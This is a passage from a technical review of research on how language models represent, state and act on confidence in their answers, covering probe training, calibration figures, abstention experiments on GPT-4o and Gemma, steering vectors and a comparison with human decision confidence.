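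3. A script replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both in the reasoning and at the end.
4. Another language model checks that the wording still fits the new number.
5. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of these responses.

In one example, Qwen3-14B names York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score is 66, so the training text keeps York as the answer but lowers the confidence to 66.

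The table compares this method's ECE with that of two alternatives. All training used TriviaQA. The other datasets, EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA, are collections of factual questions.

| Stated confidence | Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B, other sets | Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | Ministral-3-8B, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| Before training, recalibrated | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.020 | 0.316 |
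| After training on the model's actual accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.123 | 0.251 |
| After training on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.029 | 0.140 |

On TriviaQA, simple recalibration did as well as training on the probe's scores, but it transferred poorly to other datasets. Training on the probe's scores also improved ranking on those datasets, raising AUROC from 0.715 to 0.783 for Qwen3-14B. When the researchers instead trained the model on its own unchanged confidences, its ECE on those datasets stayed at 0.522, so the gains came from the probe's scores.

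Surprisingly, these scores worked better than the model's actual accuracy on each question, even though they were only imperfect estimates of that accuracy. The researchers suggest that the probe's scores depend on information in the hidden state, which the model can learn to use on new questions, whereas some of the variation in its actual accuracy can only be memorised. Nearly all of the improvement in ranking came from questions the model never got right.

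The method has clear limits on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where the original Qwen3-14B got 94% of the answers right. The TriviaQA probe ranked those answers well (AUROC 0.864), but its ECE was 0.398. With so few wrong answers, most of that error must be underconfidence. The trained model avoided this underconfidence, with an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.872. But the original model's stated confidence already had an ECE of 0.045, so training improved the ranking without improving calibration. The original model's figures cover only the 70% of its responses that had a readable score.

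The probe is also better at identifying which questions the model can answer than which of its answers are right. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was only 0.65. When that model chose the same wrong MMLU option in every ordering of the options, the probe's average score was still 0.67. The trained model stated a confidence of 0.69 in such cases, lower than the original's 0.89 but still far too high.

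### A good estimate reported badly, or no estimate at all?

Many of these researchers believe that the model has a good estimate but reports it badly. Sarfati and colleagues call overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric argument for the same view. They trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B answers a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence. Both probes worked, but their directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a stated-confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%.

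Probes at right angles can still measure related quantities. Suppose every hidden state is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A probe that reads only the first number is at right angles to one that reads only the second, yet the two always give the same score. The angle also depends on the method. Miao and Ungar compared differences between averages instead, and the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response.

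The rival explanation is that the probe learns from its labels to make an estimate that the model never makes. For example, a probe can learn from labels how a question's subject and type relate to correctness, even if the model doesn't use the subject or type to judge its answer. In the Gemma study, the model apparently didn't use some of the information that probes could read. Probes could predict correctness from the token just after the newline, but changing the hidden state there had no effect on stated confidence.

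Better calibration alone can't be used to choose between the two explanations, because stated confidence can also be rescaled using labels. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B's recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015. The difference in AUROC is stronger evidence, since rescaling can't produce it. The probe's AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.825 for stated confidence, so the hidden state contains information about correctness that is missing from the stated number.

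The information a model has about whether its answer is correct may be mostly about the question. Ghosh and colleagues found that word counts largely matched their early probes on factual recall. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that, in all but one comparison, a model's correctness was predicted better by the average confidence of many models than by its own confidence. This doesn't rule out that a model has some private information about its own answers, because an average over many models is also less noisy than one model's judgement. But much of what looks like self-knowledge could be a sense of which questions are hard for models in general.

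Training a model on probe scores shows that it can learn to state this information, but not that it used the information as an estimate before training. A more direct test would steer the model along the correctness direction, rather than the stated-confidence direction, and check whether its stated confidence changes. The Gemma interventions don't test this, because their steering vectors came from answers that differed in stated confidence but were all correct. They show that an internal state controls the model's stated confidence, but not that this state is more accurate than the number the model gives.

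## Do models act on their internal confidence?

A model can express doubt by declining to answer, without stating a number, but it might also decline because of a question's topic or wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tests in four phases whether confidence drives the choice to answer or decline. Most of its results come from GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model from 2024. The steering experiment needed access to hidden states, so it used the open model Gemma 3 27B.

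### Measuring confidence before abstention is possible

In phase 1, each model had to pick one of four options for each of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. To improve calibration, the researchers divided the logits by a constant fitted on 1,000 other questions. They then used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. For GPT-4o, the constant was 4.1, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.257 to 0.037.

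In phase 2, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence was measured in the earlier run, so the option to abstain can't have affected it.

The team modelled the choice with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

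Here $C$ is the phase 1 confidence and $D$ is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. With $D$ at its average, the fitted curve for GPT-4o is roughly

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\left(\frac{0.77 - C}{0.20}\right)$$

GPT-4o abstains less often as its confidence rises, but the change is gradual, with no sharp cutoff. Its probability of abstaining is 0.73 at 57% confidence, 0.5 at 77%, and 0.34 at 90%.

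The confidence level at which GPT-4o abstains half the time is uncertain. The coefficients printed for a regression on confidence alone put it at 56%, but the other, higher estimate fits better because GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions even though its average confidence was at least 60%.

| Model | Abstained | Right when forced to answer | Right when it chose to answer | Half-way point |
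|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 64% | 69% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 68% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 55% | 57% | 38% |

The fourth column is calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers. The study's text gives slightly higher figures for Qwen and Gemma, which don't match those shares. Abstaining raised accuracy by only 2 to 9 percentage points. GPT-4o's confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75. Assuming that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, about 82% of GPT-4o's remaining answers would have been right if it had abstained strictly on its least confident 56.6% of questions. A simple confidence cutoff would therefore have improved its accuracy much more than its actual abstentions did, at the same abstention rate.

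Confidence was still by far the best predictor the team tested. Its standardised effect was 0.99, about ten times the effect of difficulty, the match between retrieved Wikipedia text and the question, or the strongest feature of the question's wording. The comparison with wording slightly overstates the advantage of confidence. The team summarised the wording in ten numbers, which kept 23% of the variation in a fuller numerical summary, and the factor of ten is relative to the strongest of these numbers, not all ten combined. Word counts, a strong baseline in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, would have been a harder comparison.

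The predictors also leave most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices about whether to abstain unexplained. McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average abstention rate and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.106 for confidence alone and 0.139 for all the predictors together.

### Steering Gemma towards answering

Phase 2 shows only a correlation. Bending the path of hidden states or ablating entropy neurons changes output confidence, but those experiments didn't give the model a way to abstain. Phase 3 did both in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The researchers built a steering vector as follows:

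1. They ran questions with the fifth option and saved the hidden state at the last prompt token, just before the answer.
2. They kept only questions that Gemma answered correctly, so that the vector wouldn't reflect accuracy.
3. For each question, they subtracted the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best real option.
4. They chose 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one, balancing how often Gemma had picked each option number.
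5. They subtracted the average hidden state of the small-gap group from that of the large-gap group.

They scaled the vector to 3% of the hidden state's length and then multiplied it by between 0.5 and 2, so it was at most 6% of that length. Ferrando and colleagues used a far larger vector to make Gemma 2 decline to answer.

The team added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time, from layer 30 to layer 40 in the middle of the network, on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

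### Splitting the effect in two

Steering could increase abstention by lowering Gemma's confidence, or by making Gemma demand more confidence before it answers. Mediation analysis tries to separate such routes. The team measured the change in confidence as

$$M_1 = \Delta\max_i C_i - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the unsteered run, $C_i$ is the probability of real option $i$ and $C_{\text{abstain}}$ is the probability of the fifth option. To measure a change in the decision rule, $M_2$, they fitted one curve relating the best option's probability to abstention with steering and another without it. $M_2$ is the difference between the two curves at a question's level of confidence.

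The effect through each route is the change in the measure per unit of steering, multiplied by the change in the log-odds of abstaining per unit of the measure. In total, one unit of steering lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82.

| Route | Steering's effect on the measure | The measure's effect on abstention | Product | Relative to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted confidence | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
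| Changed decision rule | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither | | | −0.32 | 39% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because effects on log-odds don't sum exactly in this kind of model, so they aren't shares of a whole. They still suggest that shifted confidence mattered more than a changed rule. In a version that left out $M_2$ and also controlled for difficulty, the figure for shifted confidence was 71%.

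### Confidence or the decision itself?

The steering vector was based on the gap between the probabilities of the best option and abstaining, so it may represent the decision whether to answer as well as the model's confidence. In the large-gap group, the best option had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the small-gap group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27, so the model was both less confident and closer to abstaining.

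The mediation analysis can't resolve this, because $M_1$ is a change in the same gap. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than each of the other four. Any vector that makes it abstain on a question it would otherwise answer has to close that gap, whatever the vector represents.

Suppose a vector only raised the logit of the fifth option, abstaining, and the probabilities started at Gemma's averages without steering, 0.37 for the best real option and 0.25 for abstaining. If the vector doubles the weight of abstaining in the softmax, these probabilities become 0.30 and 0.40, and Gemma abstains. $M_1$ is then −0.22, which would count as a loss of confidence in the analysis. But the relative probabilities of the four real answers haven't changed, and the best one still has 49% of their combined probability.

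A better mediator would be the best option's share among the four real answers. The researchers use this rescaling elsewhere in the study, but not in the mediation analysis. A vector built from phase 1, where abstaining wasn't an option, would also have been cleaner. The researchers chose phase 2 because steering vectors should come from the setting in which they are used.

Phase 1 also provided direct evidence that Gemma's hidden states contain more information about abstention than the two confidence measures do. The state just before the answer predicted whether Gemma would later abstain. After the team removed what output confidence and stated confidence could explain, the remaining signal had an AUROC of 0.77. It was still 0.75 after they controlled for the probabilities of all four options and their entropy. The study did not identify what this signal is. The steering vector may include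 some of it, since both come from the same token position.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up, avoids part of the problem. Kumaran derived the steering direction from Gemma 4 31B's hidden states associated with stated confidence, recorded before the prompt mentioned abstaining. Steering along this direction still changed how often the model later abstained. This is better evidence that something like confidence affects abstention, although the direction could still partly reflect an early tendency to stand by the answer.

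### Abstaining below an instructed threshold

In phase 4, the prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than $T$% confident, with $T$ running from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The model had to rate its confidence silently and then write a single number, so it couldn't work out the rating in text.

Both the threshold and the phase 1 confidence affected GPT-4o's choices, with standardised effects of about the same size (1.03 and 1.09). With confidence in percent, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and abstain was about

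$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

At a confidence of 80%, this gives 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80%. GPT-4o is much more cautious. If the prompt sets a threshold of 80%, it abstains on about three quarters of the questions on which its confidence is 80%. The formula also implies that the model would usually abstain below a confidence of 54% even with a threshold of 0, although a fitted line can be wrong at the extremes.

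At a confidence of 80%, the switching point was 54% in Gemma, 67% in Qwen and 76% in DeepSeek. DeepSeek followed the instruction most closely on average, but its transition was the most gradual of the four models. Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 percentage points.

Gemma largely failed to follow the original prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The team wrote 20 paraphrases with another model's help and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. The result therefore shows that Gemma can follow a threshold, but doesn't establish that it normally does. Gemma's confidence also predicted its choices, and the choice of prompt doesn't explain this because the team didn't select the prompt for that effect.

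The study concludes that instructed thresholds mainly change the decision rule, not the underlying confidence, because phase 1 confidence predicts abstention at every threshold. But the researchers measured that confidence once, in a separate run, so the instructions could not have affected it. In phase 4, the real options' probabilities did change with the threshold. That doesn't settle whether the underlying confidence changed, because any probability that moves to the fifth option has to come from the other four.

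### What the hidden state contains before the answer

The team also trained linear probes on Gemma's phase 1 hidden states at the last prompt token. At layer 37, the probes explained 58% of the variance in calibrated output confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence, which Gemma gave in a separate run after seeing its own answer. At the last layer, they explained 74% of the variance in output confidence. The last hidden state determines the output exactly, so the unexplained 26% reflects the limits of a linear probe with about 2,000 examples.

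The probes explained nothing at the end of the question, before the options appeared. In this test, confidence seems to depend on how the model processes the options, not just on the question's topic.

A probe on these states predicted correctness only modestly (AUROC 0.59). The information it added to the two confidence measures didn't help predict abstention (0.51). The researchers conclude that Gemma doesn't use any privileged knowledge of whether it is right. The probe is too weak to rule out that Gemma uses such knowledge, but the result gives no sign of it.

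Stated confidence helped predict abstention, even though it predicted correctness poorly. In GPT-4o, its AUROC for correctness was 0.55, compared with 0.75 for output confidence. Adding stated confidence to a regression that predicted abstention from output confidence and the other predictors raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215.

Kumaran compared how well confidence predicts a model's decisions with how well it predicts correctness, using four models that answer without written reasoning and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, stated its confidence on a scale of ten phrases, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. The median difference for output confidence was 0.02.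 The pattern for stated confidence also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations with reasoning models.

The difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model withholds every answer whose stated confidence falls below some level, stated confidence will predict the decision perfectly, regardless of how well it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that output confidence could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). So part of a model's stated confidence seems to be a readiness to stand by its answer.

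In Gemma 4, probes on the model's internal state right after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Some gap is expected because the decision depends on the model's own computation, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have.

### Comparing logits with human confidence

Neuroscientists have a standard account of how people and animals judge their own simple decisions. The evidence for one of two answers has a true strength $\Delta$, but the brain registers a noisy version of it:

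$$d = \Delta + \text{noise}$$

The sign of this decision variable, $d$, determines the choice, and its size determines the confidence. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the difference between two answer logits behaves like $d$. If only two answers are possible, the size of this difference determines the probability of the more likely answer. For example, a difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88.

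The account predicts that choices and logit differences follow the evidence, and that answers with larger logit differences are more often right even when the evidence is equally strong. It also predicts something less obvious about mistakes. The table shows the predictions for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Strength of evidence | Right answers | Average size of $d$ when right | Average size of $d$ when wrong |
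|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises for right answers but falls for wrong ones. This drop occurs because noise must push $d$ across zero to cause an error, and when the evidence is strong, it rarely pushes $d$ far past zero. On a plot, the two trends diverge in a pattern called the folded X. A score can predict correctness without producing this pattern.

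A language model gives the same logits each time it sees the same input, so the researchers introduced noise by making many images with the same strength of evidence but different irrelevant details. The models judged which of two patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was round or angular.

Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed the folded X on all three tasks. Gemma 3 12B showed it on shape and size, but on contrast its confidence in wrong answers stayed flat. Gemma 4 12B showed it on contrast and shape. The team excluded Gemma 4's size results because the model was right only 51% of the time. Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model, was tested only on contrast and showed the pattern there. Qwen and Gemma 3 also showed it when judging which of two cities had more people, although they were right only about 61% of the time.

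A preference for one answer can produce the same pattern without any noise. In the size task, Qwen tended to choose the upper circle unless the lower one was larger by about 0.08 on the team's scale. Suppose the logit difference were exactly $10(\Delta - 0.08)$, where positive values favour the lower circle. At $\Delta = -0.04$ the logit difference is −1.2 and the answer is right. At $\Delta = +0.04$ and $+0.06$ it is −0.4 and −0.2, and both answers are wrong. Here the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when the evidence is equally strong, and its confidence in wrong answers falls as the evidence grows.

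This could explain part of the results for circles and cities. In the cities task, Qwen chose the first option 65% of the time. It is less of a problem for the shape task, because the team measured evidence from each model's own switching point. It is also less of a problem for contrast, because Qwen's preference was small compared with the range over which its choices changed.

The folded X did not appear on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, such as whether two groups contain the same number of objects. The team blurred the images to make the questions harder. Confidence in right answers rose with sharper images, as predicted, but confidence in wrong answers did not fall as predicted. It was roughly flat in three of the four tests and rose in the other. The logit difference still helped predict whether an answer was correct, raising AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 over blur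 alone.

Kumaran and colleagues consider the CLEVR result unresolved rather than a failure of the account. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows what the decision variable should look like in these tests. That is reasonable, but it leaves the account with no testable prediction about confident mistakes on most questions people ask language models. Even where the pattern appears, we can't tell from it whether the logits represent a probability of being right or just the strength of the evidence, because both would rank the answers in the same order.

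Qwen was also instructed to abstain on the contrast task unless its confidence in its answer was at least 60%. It abstained on 87.7% of the images, and 99.95% of the answers it gave were right. But 91.2% of the withheld answers were right too, so Qwen applied a far stricter standard than the 60% threshold.

The logit difference predicted which answers Qwen would withhold with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the strength of the evidence. The study calls Qwen's policy near-optimal because 91.6% of the choices matched a rule that withholds the same number of answers, starting with those that have the smallest logit differences. But two unrelated rules that each withheld 87.7% of the answers would agree on 78% of them by chance. Qwen's choices followed the ranking of its confidence fairly well, but they did not follow the 60% level in the instruction.
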